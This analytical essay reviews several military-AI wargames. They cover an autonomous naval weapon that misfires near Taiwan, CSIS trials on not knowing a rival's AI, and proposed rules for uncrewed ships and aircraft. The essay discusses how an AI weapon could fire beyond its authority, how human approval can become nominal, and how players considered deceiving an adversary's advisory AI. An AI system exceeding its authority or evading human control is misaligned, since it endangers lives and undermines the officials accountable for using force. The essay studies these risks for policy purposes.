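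The organizers then introduced the third treatment, in which some teams learned that China meant to exploit the accident. Lamparth and colleagues call this the revisionist version. In it, American intelligence reports that Xi said in a secret speech that the time is ripe to reunite the motherland. China declares the seas around Taiwan its internal waters and moves to regulate all flights to and from the island.

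The other teams faced a China that preferred the status quo. In their scenario, China still denounces the United States and announces live-fire exercises that will close parts of the Taiwan Strait. But its foreign ministry calls for calm, American intelligence sees no new deployments, and the militia and coast guard withdraw from around the carrier group.

The two versions differ in China's intentions, its public statements, its legal claims and the position of its boats, so if teams responded differently, nobody could tell which of these was the cause. The players also had an easier task than real officials, who seldom get a timely report of a rival's secret speech. The treatment tests whether people respond to a rival's intentions once they know them, but not whether they would infer those intentions correctly from ambiguous evidence.

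Teams described a response plan in their own words and ticked any of 14 listed actions. The military actions ranged from deterrence to invasion. The rest included conscription, more arms production, diplomacy, economic punishment, economic incentives, special operations, information campaigns, cyber operations, and intelligence gathering at home or abroad. None of the boxes covered apologizing, compensating the families, or switching the system off. Teams could include these in their written plans, but the paper's statistics are based on the boxes.

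After the accident, some teams had to deal with the results of their own advice to use automatic fire, while others had opposed it and been overruled by the president. Either experience might affect how forcefully a team wanted to respond.

The accident also unfolds at human speed. *Digital Flashpoint*, the Hoover Institution's announcement of its October 2025 panel in Washington, listed preventing a "flash war" among the topics, but the game does not test that danger. Only one side's weapon fires, no Chinese system fires back automatically, and the players have time to discuss what to do. The game tests whether people can contain an accident when they have time to think, a more favorable situation than the one Scharre described.

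### What changed the teams' advice

Lamparth and colleagues found no statistically detectable effect of the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training on what the teams recommended. China's posture did affect the recommendations, but the table that reports this doesn't show the size or direction of the effect. Teams were presumably tougher when China was trying to take control of Taiwan's seas and airspace.

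An earlier version of the paper covered only 107 players in 21 teams. In it, Lamparth and colleagues noted a tendency for accuracy to matter, but it was not statistically significant. The tendency disappeared in the larger sample. It may have been due to chance, although a small real effect could also appear in one sample and not in the other.

Forty-eight teams provide limited evidence for "no effect." Each team submitted one set of recommendations, so the 214 experts provide only 48 observations, or about 24 on each side of a comparison. By a standard calculation that is not in the paper, the true difference would have to be about 40 percentage points for a study of this size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. For example, 30 percent of teams with the less accurate weapon might approve automatic fire, compared with 70 percent of teams with the more accurate one. The study would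 miss a 20-point difference, which most policymakers would consider large, about seven times in ten. With the original 21 teams, the difference would have had to be more than 50 points for the same chance of detection.

The combined effects of treatments are harder still to study. For instance, players might care about accuracy only when the crew is well trained, because a poorly trained crew could misuse even an accurate system. Testing this means comparing four groups of about 12 teams each, and the effect would have to be roughly twice as large as that of a single treatment for the study to detect it reliably.

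By the same reasoning, the effect found for China's posture is probably large, since it showed up with so few teams. However, small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

If accuracy really made little difference, players may have reasoned that any of these weapons would eventually make a mistake. They may have had a firm view about letting machines kill people, which no test result would change. Or they may have paid little attention to one line in a long briefing. The reason matters in a real crisis, because officials who refuse on principle to let a machine fire would be equally cautious with a better weapon, while officials who overlook the accuracy figure might approve a bad one.

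The paper describes the human teams' individual choices mainly by comparing them with those of language models. The teams were less inclined than the models to choose "hold fire unless fired upon." They also chose fully automatic fire less often than GPT-3.5 did, and AI targeting with human approval less often than GPT-4 did. These comparisons suggest some reluctance to use the weapon, but they do not show how many teams refused it.

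The finding about posture is more useful for anyone trying to contain an accident. It suggests that China's behavior in the days afterward, such as pulling its boats back and calling for calm, could change the advice an American president receives. But it does not show that China's behavior matters more than the weapon's quality, because the game tested how accuracy and training affected advice before the accident, and how posture affected advice after it.

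### Counting aggression

Lamparth and colleagues also scored each set of choices for aggressiveness. They counted the aggressive actions, subtracted the de-escalatory ones and adjusted for the total number of actions. The score depends heavily on how they classified each action, which they acknowledge was subjective.

In the first move, they counted three orders as de-escalatory: holding fire unless fired upon, holding fire unless the president approves, and holding fire at all costs. They counted everything else as aggressive, including the order that people should choose the targets and decide when to fire. Two teams that both tell their ships to hold fire unless fired upon would get the same score, even if one lets the AI shoot by itself and the other keeps the AI out of the decision entirely. The game was built to study the choice between those two uses of AI.

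The scoring of the second move is even more lopsided. Of the 14 actions, only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory. The other 12, including defending, deterring and gathering intelligence, count as aggressive and raise the score. A team that chose diplomacy and a military draft would score zero, while a team that chose diplomacy, domestic intelligence gathering and foreign intelligence gathering would score as aggressive.

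Some intelligence gathering is arguably escalatory, since a rival may misread extra surveillance flights. But a government that has just killed foreign citizens by accident also badly needs to know how the other side is reacting, and it can gather much of that information without the rival seeing.

Lamparth and colleagues defend the score as a way to compare people with language models, not as an absolute measure. That is reasonable up to a point, since a score that misclassifies some actions can still show which group is more aggressive. The comparison is less reliable if one group chooses the misclassified actions more often. A group that selects more actions in the second move will also tend to look more aggressive, because most of the available actions are aggressive.

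They used the same classification to study whether teams behaved consistently. The probability of aggressive choices in the second move was 0.94 (95 percent range about 0.86 to 1.00) after aggressive choices in the first, and 0.65 (about 0.50 to 0.78) after restrained ones. The ranges do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Read literally, aggressive teams nearly always stayed aggressive, and about two-thirds of restrained teams became aggressive after the accident.

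There are two reasons to doubt that reading. A team could make both kinds of choice in the first move, so the "aggressive" and "restrained" teams are not separate groups. Ticking a box about who should decide to fire also counted as an aggressive choice, even if the team ordered its ships to hold fire.

Both figures also appear to be shares of all the teams, which is another reason not to rely on them as evidence that early restraint leads to later restraint. In the earlier version of the paper, with 21 teams, the figures were 0.905 and 0.667. These equal 19/21 and 14/21, and their margins of error also come in twenty-firsts. The later figures fit the same pattern, since 45/48 is 0.94 and 31/48 is 0.65. If so, 45 of the 48 teams made an aggressive choice in both moves, and 31 made a restrained choice in the first and an aggressive one in the second. The gap between the figures might then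 mean only that fewer teams had made any restrained choice in the first move. This is an inference from the numbers, and the paper does not confirm it.

### When China could respond

A count of aggressive choices also doesn't show whether those choices would have made the crisis worse. Hoover's game ended with the players' second set of recommendations, so they never found out. A modified version that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in December 2023 gives a hint, because a team of institute staff played China and could respond to each American decision. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes what happened.

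The crisis again begins in 2026 with a disabled American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait, and Chinese forces keep other ships from helping it. The human players on the American side took a hard line from the start. They threatened force, launched offensive cyber operations, imposed broad sanctions, and reflagged merchant ships so that the navy could escort them through the strait. After an attack on an American satellite, they told Beijing they considered it an act of war. But they concluded that Kinmen and Matsu, islands Taiwan holds close to the Chinese coast, could not be defended, and they did not authorize force to protect them.

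China backed down, but in a parallel game against a more conciliatory American committee played by GPT-4, the same Chinese team attacked the two islands to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan. Jaffer and Jones suggest that the human American team's willingness to take risks deterred the Chinese team.

By Hoover's scoring, nearly all of the human team's actions were aggressive, yet its crisis ended without an invasion. That outcome fits an old argument for firmness, that a rival testing what it can get away with may stop when it meets resistance. But a rival that already fears an attack may take firmness as proof that one is coming. An accidental killing makes this second response more likely, because China would have suffered the first deaths and its public would be demanding retaliation.

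One game cannot settle which response is more common. Jaffer and Jones also note that the Chinese team was not fully separated from the human team's meetings, so it may have known more about American resolve than a real opponent would. The Chinese team's members were Americans, who may have backed down where Chinese leaders would not. The institute described the game as a first attempt and called for more rigorous ones.

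### The same accident from the Chinese side

In the version that Keating joined in Washington in fall 2025, the untested AI system was Chinese, and the participants played vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces. According to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, all the groups, including Keating's, insisted on human approval for every shot despite the organizers' assurances about the system's reliability, and they stuck to that decision however dangerous the crisis became.

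Horowitz argued in 2019 that few things matter more to a military in a crisis than knowing what is happening and keeping control of decisions. The players' behavior was consistent with that argument. If most of the 48 American teams felt the same way, that might explain why accuracy had so little effect on them, since a team that will not let a machine fire by itself has less need to know how often the machine is wrong. But Keating describes a single event and does not give the number of groups.

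After the scripted malfunction killed American service members, politicians and media in the United States demanded retaliation, and American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy. Chinese intelligence then reported that President Trump was close to declaring a formal alliance with Taiwan and basing troops there. The accident thus threatened to bring about what the Chinese players were trying to prevent. In the American version with a revisionist China, the injured side also uses the accident to change Taiwan's status. Many accidents at sea end more quietly, so the scenario is a demanding test of crisis management rather than a forecast.

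The designers also chose to make human approval fail, so the game provides no evidence about how often it would fail in reality. Keating does not explain how a system that needed permission came to fire. The software might have ignored its settings, or an officer might have approved a shot because the system had misidentified the target.

The first kind of failure is an engineering problem. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency now at the Center for the Governance of AI, a think tank, told Keating that meaningful human control requires at least that a system never exceed its authority. Engineers can test for that and build a physical barrier between the software and the gun.

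A person who approves a bad shot is harder to guard against, because the safeguard appears to be working. In the Lawfare podcast *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), Keating asked what a human in the loop is worth if all of that person's information comes from AI. Schneider, who runs Hoover's games and used to be an Air Force intelligence officer, told him that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain how uncertain their information is or to ask where it came from. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment," and harder to see what lies behind it.

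The people usually cited for overruling a faulty warning also had more time than a ship's officer would. Petrov could wait to see whether the reported missiles were real. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, could also wait when officials woke him one night with a report that Soviet submarines had launched missiles. Anderson and colleagues recount that he waited a few minutes before deciding whether to wake Carter, and never had to wake him. An officer on a destroyer, looking at a fast boat a few hundred meters away, might have only seconds to decide whether the machine was right.

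## A randomized game about not knowing a rival's AI

The players in Hoover's game knew roughly how accurate their own weapon was, but governments know far less about a rival's software, which the rival has good reason to hide. In early 2023, the Futures Lab at CSIS ran two tabletop exercises to test whether that ignorance changes how experienced officials handle a crisis. Benjamin Jensen, the lab's director, and two colleagues concluded that AI is as likely to stabilize a crisis as to destabilize it.

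### Green, Purple and Orange

The 29 players made decisions for Green, a nuclear-armed state. Green has a defense treaty with a small country, Orange, which has a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. Green and Purple clearly resemble the United States and China, although the treaty makes Orange more like Japan or the Philippines than Taiwan. CSIS invented the countries so that players' opinions of real ones would bias them less, but acknowledged that some bias would remain.

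The organizers randomly assigned players to two groups, which met in separate rooms. The informed group learned the extent of Purple's AI capabilities and that they were on a par with Green's. The uninformed group knew that Purple used AI but not how far its military and government relied on it. The packets were otherwise identical, including Green's two objectives, which were to deter Purple from attacking Green's allies and to limit the risk of a wider war.

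The informed players therefore knew more about Purple's AI and also knew from the estimate that Purple was not ahead. The uninformed players had to consider that Purple's AI might be better than their own, so any difference between the groups might come from fear of being behind rather than just from knowing less.

### A rival that always escalates

In the 1.5-sided script, Purple moved from a standoff to a limited strike and then to a region-wide attack, whatever Green did. The players did not know Purple's moves were fixed, so they had to consider how it might respond.

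Such a script provides little evidence about how dangerous a real crisis would be. A player who responded mildly in the first round saw Purple attack anyway, and might reasonably have concluded that mildness had failed. CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, on an earlier game about the war in Ukraine, acknowledged that "a degree of escalation is built into the game." That game had players on both sides, but the organizers scripted the main events. After a scripted missile strike on Poland, the NATO players' average rating of the risk in their own responses rose from 4.1 to 5.8 out of 10, while the benefit they expected barely changed. CSIS attributed this partly to people's tendency to gamble when they face losses. The players may also have had fewer good options as the script worsened their situation.

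Organizers can use the design more loosely. Slides for another 1.5-sided game, from the Hoover Institution (2023), describe organizers playing the adversary and linking the second move to the first. In the CSIS game, by contrast, Purple's actions were fixed, so its AI could not act and appeared only as a paragraph in an intelligence estimate.

### Round one: signals and surveillance

Each player began by picking three responses from a menu of 24: six diplomatic, six informational, six military and six economic. The organizers ranked the options from 1 to 6 by how escalatory they were. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the kinds of response they chose or in how forceful those responses were. No player chose only one kind.

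The informed group picked the mildest level ten times and the uninformed group four times. The informed group picked level three 14 times (36 percent of its picks) and the uninformed group 23 times (60 percent). CSIS suggests that the informed players trusted Purple's AI to detect a faint signal, while the uninformed players used stronger signals to test what Purple could do and how determined it was.

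This explanation is based on very few players. The percentages imply about 39 picks by 13 players in each group, so the table seems to leave out about three of the 29 players. If every pick were independent, a gap as large as the one at level three would occur by chance roughly one time in 20. But each player made three picks after a group discussion, and a gap could have appeared at any of six levels, so the probability of a chance result is probably higher than that.

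CSIS reports no difference in the average level of escalation between the two groups, so the informed group was not necessarily gentler. If the averages were close, the informed players must have made some forceful choices that offset their mild ones. Their choices would then have varied more than the other group's, which does not fit a simple contrast between quiet signaling and probing.

According to CSIS, the uninformed group made more diplomatic approaches because its players wanted to reduce their uncertainty about Purple's AI by talking to people. They also wanted a third party to mediate, and suggested moving ships and aircraft away from Purple. However, the informed group more often chose the mildest options, which were mostly diplomatic and intelligence activities. These findings can both be true if the uninformed players preferred more forceful kinds of diplomacy.

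Both groups wanted more surveillance of the region. They saw that it might backfire but decided that the information was worth the risk. Informed players worried that Purple's automated warning systems would be unable to distinguish a show of resolve from preparations for war. Some uninformed players thought Purple might feel compelled to send its own forces to avoid appearing weaker.

The uninformed group wanted surveillance partly to learn how Purple was using AI, which is hard to observe. An aircraft can photograph a missile battery but not the software that controls it, so Green would probably have to break into Purple's networks. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines the danger that, in a crisis between the United States and China, a state may mistake such spying for preparations for a cyberattack and strike first. Analysts worry most about an intruder in the networks that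 control nuclear weapons. But studies so far have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation.

CSIS suggests worrying less about misread surveillance because an algorithm learns from past data, in which surveillance flights are common and wars are rare, so it should treat extra flights as routine. This is reasonable for a program that estimates how likely a war is, but less convincing for a warning system, whose designers may accept many false alarms because missing one real attack would be catastrophic. They may also make up for the lack of real attacks by training it on simulated ones, and attacks would then no longer be rare in its data. Horowitz and Scharre saw the same shortage of data as a reason to distrust such systems.

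### Round two: which part of the enemy to hit

Purple then fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Orange intercepted half of them. The rest damaged a frigate, brought down two patrol aircraft and destroyed an ammunition depot. Initial reports put Orange's dead at up to 20, and four of Green's military advisers also died. Purple called the attack limited and threatened broader ones if either country responded.

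Players now had to recommend a military response and say which part of Purple's battle network it should affect. A battle network is the linked set of systems with which a military finds targets, passes on information and directs fire. The game divided it into five layers:

- sensors, such as radars and satellites;
- communications;
- processing, which includes the large data centers that run the software;
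- decision, meaning commanders and the programs that advise them;
- effectors, the weapons themselves.

The informed group leaned toward attacking the processing and decision layers, hoping to slow Purple down and deny it a decision-making advantage. The uninformed group preferred to hit weapons. Its players did not know what attacking Purple's software would achieve, but they could be fairly sure that destroying a launcher would stop it from firing. They also preferred a physical strike to a cyberattack because it would be quick and visible to other countries.

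The difference in targets was again not statistically significant. Players also rated the risk of their response on a six-point scale, from no risk to a large nuclear attack on civilians, and the groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Both groups expected Purple to retaliate with limited conventional strikes.

### The fear of blinding a rival

Purple used four of the five layers to see, communicate or decide, and players worried about what Purple would do without them. Some uninformed players feared that an attack on communications would make bad algorithms worse. A program that stops receiving data may keep giving advice based on the last data it received, such as warning that Green's bombers are approaching after they have turned back.

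CSIS gives the Soviet "dead hand," an automated system for launching nuclear weapons, as the extreme case of this fear. If a rival had something similar, an attacker who destroyed its sensors and communications to win a conventional battle might set off a nuclear launch. Laird's earlier warning was about what leaders would conclude from attacks on radars and command posts. The players also worried about what software would do when it stopped receiving data, possibly before any leader had reached a conclusion.

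Leaders who suddenly lost sight of the battlefield would also have reason to be frightened, because they could not rule out an attack on their mobile nuclear launchers. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how sensors, AI analysis and accurate conventional missiles could together threaten these launchers without the attacker using a nuclear weapon.

The informed players were wary of bombing data centers, which often share sites with power and telecommunications equipment, because civilians might die and Purple might escalate. They discussed a safer option, deceiving the AI that advised Purple's leaders, to slow the crisis and give people time to respond.

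This would probably not be safer, since it is the kind of attack that worried the Institute for Security and Technology. If Purple's leaders discovered the deception, they would also have to wonder which of their other warnings were false, and might even reject an accurate report that Green was holding back.

CNAS (2025) recommended investing in AI to protect cyber and space systems, partly to give rivals less incentive to attack them. Making networks harder to disable would help with the problem that Green's players faced, but militaries would still need to know which systems also serve nuclear forces.

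### Round three: the uninformed group hits harder

In the last round, Purple attacked Orange and Green with conventional weapons. It tried to kill Orange's leaders and destroyed more than 30 percent of Orange's combat power. It also hit Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars, bomber airfields and ports that supported submarines. Green lost a tenth of its air and naval forces, and Purple threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck again.

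Players in both groups thought they were now at war. They saw a greater risk that Purple would respond to their next move with conventional strikes on Green's nuclear forces. The two groups' ratings of this risk did not differ significantly. In discussion, the informed players were more worried about a limited nuclear attack.

The only statistically significant difference that CSIS reports between the two groups was in their choice of military response. The informed group chose limited strikes, which its players saw as a message to Purple's leaders and their algorithms that a way out remained. The uninformed group chose a heavier but still conventional attack. Its players wanted greater force to make up for what they did not know, and they argued for "escalating to de-escalate," which means hitting hard enough to persuade the enemy to stop.

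CSIS concludes that not knowing a rival's algorithms makes escalation more likely, but only after fighting has begun. This is plausible, and it would matter a great deal for the United States and China because neither is likely to know everything about the other's military AI. Pressure to find out more could also become dangerous if one side used force partly to see how the other's systems would react.

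One significant result in a game of this size is weak evidence, however. CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups. Suppose that knowing about Purple's AI had no effect on anything. Six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would still produce at least one significant result about 26 percent of the time. (This calculation is not in the CSIS report.)

The players also talked to one another before they chose, so one advocate of escalating to de-escalate could have persuaded many of the others, and the statistics would still count each player's choice as separate evidence. With so few people, random assignment could also easily have put more hawkish players in one group. CSIS acknowledges that age, gender and type of experience could have affected the results.

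Even if the difference was real, AI may have had little to do with it. Officials who did not know how many missiles Purple had left might have hit just as hard. To test this, the organizers would have needed another group that knew all about Purple's AI but lacked some other important fact.

Round three also included the kind of attack that players had worried about inflicting on Purple. Green lost satellites and early-warning radars, but its players still kept their response below the nuclear level. This is mildly reassuring about how experienced people respond when they have time to talk. It isn't evidence of how an automated system would respond in the same position, because Green's players made all of its decisions themselves.

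### Whether AI is escalatory in itself

CSIS argues that if AI made crises more dangerous, the two groups should have behaved differently from the start. But they behaved similarly, and players in both looked for ways to talk to Purple and slow events down. The report therefore attributes the danger mainly to how people use algorithms during a crisis, and states that AI "does not pose risks on its own."

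The experiment cannot support such a broad conclusion, because Purple had AI in both versions. The groups differed in what they knew about that AI, so the game tested the effect of that knowledge. To test the effect of AI itself, at least one group would have had to face a Purple without any. CSIS suggests this for future work, along with a version in which the rival has more AI, but still says in its summary that "varying levels" of AI had no observable effect on strategy.

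Jensen's earlier work on cyber operations had a stronger design in this respect. For the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), he and Brandon Valeriano surveyed about 3,000 adults in the United States, Russia and Israel and asked them to advise Green in another dispute with Purple. The crisis began with a cyber incident for some respondents but not others, and only some could choose cyber responses. About one respondent in ten chose to escalate, and outside Russia the cyber elements seemed to make little difference. Jensen and Valeriano concluded that cyber operations are "not inherently escalatory."

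The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that works for the Pentagon, objected that claims about cyber operations calming crises were "extrapolations rather than direct findings," because the studies behind them were not designed to test them. The objection applies even more to the AI game, which had no version without AI and about a hundredth as many participants. With 14 or 15 players in each group, the groups' choices would have to differ by about 50 percentage points for the game to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

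Because Purple was scripted, the game could also test only half of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. It could show whether uncertainty made Green's players harsher, but not whether their precautions would have frightened Purple. When Green sent surveillance aircraft, for example, Purple's AI could not mistake them for the start of an attack. CSIS says its results run counter to the claim that AI leads to inadvertent escalation through this dilemma, but such escalation depends on how the other side reacts.

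The game also left out most of the ways AI might start a crisis. No weapon misfired, no program gave Green false information, and no machines exchanged fire in a flash war. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that failures already seen in civilian AI, such as those caused by poor training data or deliberate tampering, may have lethal and escalatory effects in a conflict. The game included no such failures, so it provides no evidence about that risk.

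The scenario also favored stability because both rivals could retaliate after a nuclear attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that states confident of this ability have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. A less secure rival might automate more and act sooner. The situation given to CSIS's informed group favored stability too, since neither side was ahead in AI and players therefore had no advantage to be overconfident about. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a game with 580 players to explore, among other things, whether new technology might make one side dangerously overconfident.

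### Whether leaders would stay in charge

Much of the report's optimism depends on people making the important decisions. CSIS writes that there will "almost certainly be a human in the loop" and that no senior leader is likely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. The second claim is probably right, and the players' interest in direct talks with Purple's leaders is consistent with it. But the game tested neither claim, because Green's players chose from a printed menu and had no AI to delegate to, and Purple's decisions were scripted.

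Leaders can also lose much of their control while keeping the final decision. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* describes reports that Israeli officers using the Lavender targeting system sometimes spent only 20 seconds checking a target, and confirmed only that the person was male. The reports rely on six unnamed intelligence officers and remain largely unverified. If they are accurate, a person approved each strike but relied almost entirely on the system's choice of target.

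## A tabletop test of rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft

The United States and China are unlikely to show each other their military software, but they could agree on how their uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. Thomas Shugart of CNAS drafted several sets of such rules. In 2023, CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop exercise to see how much difference the rules would make in a crisis.

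### The exercise

CNAS held the exercise at a workshop in Washington, shortly after the Pentagon announced its Replicator program. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave CNAS $100,000 for the project and advised another fund to give $100,000 for the workshop. One of the project's funders attended and described the event in Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. The participants included current and former American policymakers, active and retired senior officers, diplomats, scholars and experts from leading AI companies. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

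Shugart and Scharre first led a discussion of Shugart's draft paper. Some participants who had recently joined unofficial talks with Chinese experts explained what they thought Beijing might accept. The subject was so new that one person believed the group had spent more hours on it that day than anyone had before.

Schneider then ran the scenario, which is set in 2030. China is holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands, disputed islands in the South China Sea, and the United States sends a carrier group to support the Philippines. Both countries have large numbers of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft in the area, some controlled remotely and some run by AI. The organizers divided the participants into groups, and the confidence-building measures (CBMs) that the two countries had adopted before the crisis varied by group. Each group then considered how the crisis might unfold.

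This resembles the treatments in the Hoover and CSIS games, but a workshop of this size could hardly have tested each set of rules with more than one or two groups, so any difference between groups might have come from who was in them. The players also had no Chinese team to surprise them. The exercise is therefore best read as a structured way of collecting expert opinion. Shugart's article on the project and the press report on it give only general conclusions and do not compare what the groups did.

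The players had just spent hours discussing the rules with the person who wrote them, at an event whose funders hoped such rules would work. This probably made them more willing to use the rules than officers in a real crisis would be. Yet they thought governments might set the rules aside once a crisis became serious, a conclusion that is more believable because the setting encouraged the opposite view.

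### Rules written for crews

Ships follow international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, known as COLREGs. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* points out that these require precautions an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as keeping lookouts on duty around the clock. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, says the regulations also need new provisions on lights, sound signals and distress calls. The regulations are written for ships with a master and do not settle what a remote operator is responsible for.

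The United States and China also signed a bilateral memorandum in 2014 on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, and added a supplement on aircraft in 2015. The memorandum takes its definition of a military vessel from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and from the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, guidelines that navies around the Pacific worked out together. The UN convention defines a warship as having a crew under military discipline, so an uncrewed naval vessel seems to fall outside the memorandum.

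Some of the memorandum's rules would not help much even if the definition were wider. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lights at another ship's bridge or point lasers at its personnel, but it has no rule against blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its control link, which could be just as dangerous if the drone then hits something. Commanders also should not board or salvage the other side's military vessels without consent, but it is unclear whether this protects vessels outside the definition. The usual radio frequencies may be useless too, because an uncrewed craft may not be equipped to answer on them.

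The 2015 supplement is ambiguous about how uncrewed aircraft should avoid collisions and offers little guidance for when two of them meet. The Pacific code mentions uncrewed aircraft, but it does not count uncrewed vessels as warships or provide a way to communicate with them.

A Chinese captain who sees an American drone boat approaching has no agreed way to ask what it is doing. No rule forbids the captain from jamming it as a precaution, and the American operators may take the lost signal for the start of an attack.

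In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it. The drone crashed in international waters. Shugart writes that the Russian pilot's behavior would have violated the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement if the American aircraft had had a crew.

### Three packages

In the simplest package, the United States would declare that it will apply the 2014 and 2015 memoranda and the Pacific code to its own uncrewed ships and aircraft. It would not need China's agreement and would keep the right to suspend the declaration at any time. CNAS recommends that other countries accepting the code make similar declarations at the same time, and suggests Australia, Canada, France, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea. The workshop also discussed a "shoot second" promise, under which armed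 autonomous systems would fire only if fired upon.

The second package is a minimal amendment that would add a few words to the two governments' existing agreements so that these clearly cover uncrewed craft. Each government would also promise to follow international navigation rules as far as practicable until the responsible bodies had updated them. In early 2024, the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, planned to have voluntary guidance on autonomous ships in effect in 2025 and binding rules in 2028. Either government could suspend the amendment.

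The comprehensive package would require new negotiations. Its main provisions are:

- radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft can reach uncrewed ones, where feasible;
- no blinding of an uncrewed craft's navigation sensors, and no interference with its control links;
- flying uncrewed aircraft in ways that minimize the hazard to other aircraft;
- a signal that a craft has "gone rogue," meaning that nobody has effective control of it any longer;
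- areas in which uncrewed craft would operate only unarmed;
- no nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed ships, submarines or aircraft.

Shugart doubts that either country would accept permanent unarmed areas in particular places. Instead, the agreement could define types of area, and one or both militaries could declare such areas when tension rose. Either side could also exempt its uncrewed craft from every rule except the nuclear ban for as long as it liked.

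The signal for loss of control is the provision most relevant to the accidents in the other games. In Hoover's scenario, American officials had to convince Beijing that a weapon had misfired after it killed Chinese fishermen. A warning sent before the weapon fired would be far easier to believe than an explanation afterward.

The signal would help only if the operators, or the craft itself, noticed that something was wrong, though. A program that mistakes a swerving fishing boat for an attacker may otherwise be working normally, so nothing would trigger a warning. An undersea drone like those in the Atlantic Council's game might be unable to send one without giving away its position. A government could also use the signal to disown a deliberate attack, and a rival that suspected this might ignore a genuine warning.

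The nuclear ban would break with long-standing Pentagon policy by promising that no drone carries nuclear weapons. An expert whom Shugart interviewed pointed out that the Pentagon does not discuss whether particular ships or aircraft carry them.

### What a rival can check

States that distrust each other may suspect cheating even when there is none. CNAS therefore argues that rules are more likely to last if they cover things the other side can observe for itself. The table shows how CNAS sorts the main features of an uncrewed craft.

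| Feature | What a rival can learn by watching |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and altitude | Visible if sensors can detect the craft |
| Behavior in routine encounters | Visible |
| Markings, lights and identity broadcasts | Visible; a rival can compare the broadcasts with its own sensor data |
| Weapons | Visible on some types |
| Total number in an area | Hard to count, because many are small or stealthy |
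| Owner and operator | Often unclear, because several countries may buy the same model and navies may hire contractors |
| Human or software control | Hidden |
| Orders about when to shoot | Hidden |
| Nuclear weapons aboard | Hidden |

Remotely piloted and autonomous craft differ mostly in their software. The same boat may follow a human operator's commands until it loses its radio link, then follow its own program, and look no different. Shugart therefore wrote one set of rules for all uncrewed craft. The Founders Pledge attendee agreed with this choice, but noted that the difference would become visible in a war, when it would be too late for a peacetime rule. Once both sides were jamming communications, craft that could not act alone might stop working properly.

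CNAS prefers confidence-building measures to a ban on autonomous weapons, partly because a country could turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one with a software update. CNAS also considers the weapons more or less inevitable at sea and in the air. Some are arguably in service already, such as Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it).

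Keeping orders about shooting secret is also dangerous, because a rival can try to discover them by provoking a reaction. A Chinese captain might send a patrol boat at an American drone to see whether it turned, stopped or fired. CNAS calls the result "stimulative intelligence." A "shoot second" promise could invite such tests, since Beijing would want to know whether it was true.

By CNAS's own standard, the nuclear ban looks like a poor choice. It is the only provision that neither side could suspend, yet neither could check whether the other was complying. It might still last if neither government wants to put a nuclear weapon on a craft that it could lose or a rival could pick up.

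Chinese officials may resist any formal checks. They tend to believe inspections favor the stronger country, and some Chinese experts think the United States misused arms control to gain access to Soviet society. Beijing also prefers to establish trust before verification, while Western governments usually hope verification will create trust. Rules that each side can check with its own radar and cameras avoid part of this dispute, because neither side has to admit inspectors.

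### Adopting the rules alone

According to Breaking Defense, the players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused them, or accepted and then broke them. Shugart argued that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its drones to behave this way anyway. He said a public declaration would also let Washington and its partners set the terms of the debate and put some pressure on Beijing. And if Chinese drones behaved erratically, American ones would not add to the confusion. Breaking Defense compares this to driving carefully, which leads to fewer accidents even though a reckless driver can still hit a careful one.

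The comparison works less well if one driver wants the other off the road than if both just want to get home. Shugart himself writes that China tries to discourage American military operations near its coast by making them seem risky. A Chinese captain who knew that American drones always gave way could clear them out of an area by steering at them. But American crews already face this problem, since they also have to avoid collisions, and backing down matters less when nobody is aboard.

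If the navy would program its drones to follow the rules anyway, as Shugart argues in his first reason, announcing this would change only what other countries expect. That could still help after an accident, because a government whose drones had behaved predictably for years could argue more convincingly that one strange attack was a malfunction. But Shugart acknowledges that China might become more suspicious if the United States announced first.

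The Incidents at Sea agreement is the most encouraging precedent for such rules. It reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions between American and Soviet ships, but did not end them. In the 1980s Soviet warships deliberately "shouldered" American ones, pushing against them to force them off course. The agreement is weaker evidence that rules would work if one country adopted them alone, because both navies had signed it and each could expect something in return for restraint.

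China's record of following its own agreements is less encouraging. Chinese warships have passed dangerously close to American ones several times despite the collision regulations and the 2014 memorandum, including an encounter with a destroyer in the Taiwan Strait in June 2023. A declaration that China has not signed will probably restrain it even less than these agreements have.

The case for acting alone is therefore strongest for accidents that American machines would otherwise cause. Shugart's argument for doing so depends on neither China's cooperation nor the wargame. But the exercise showed that the participating officials and officers, some of whom might have to work under such rules, did not think the rules would put the United States at a disadvantage.

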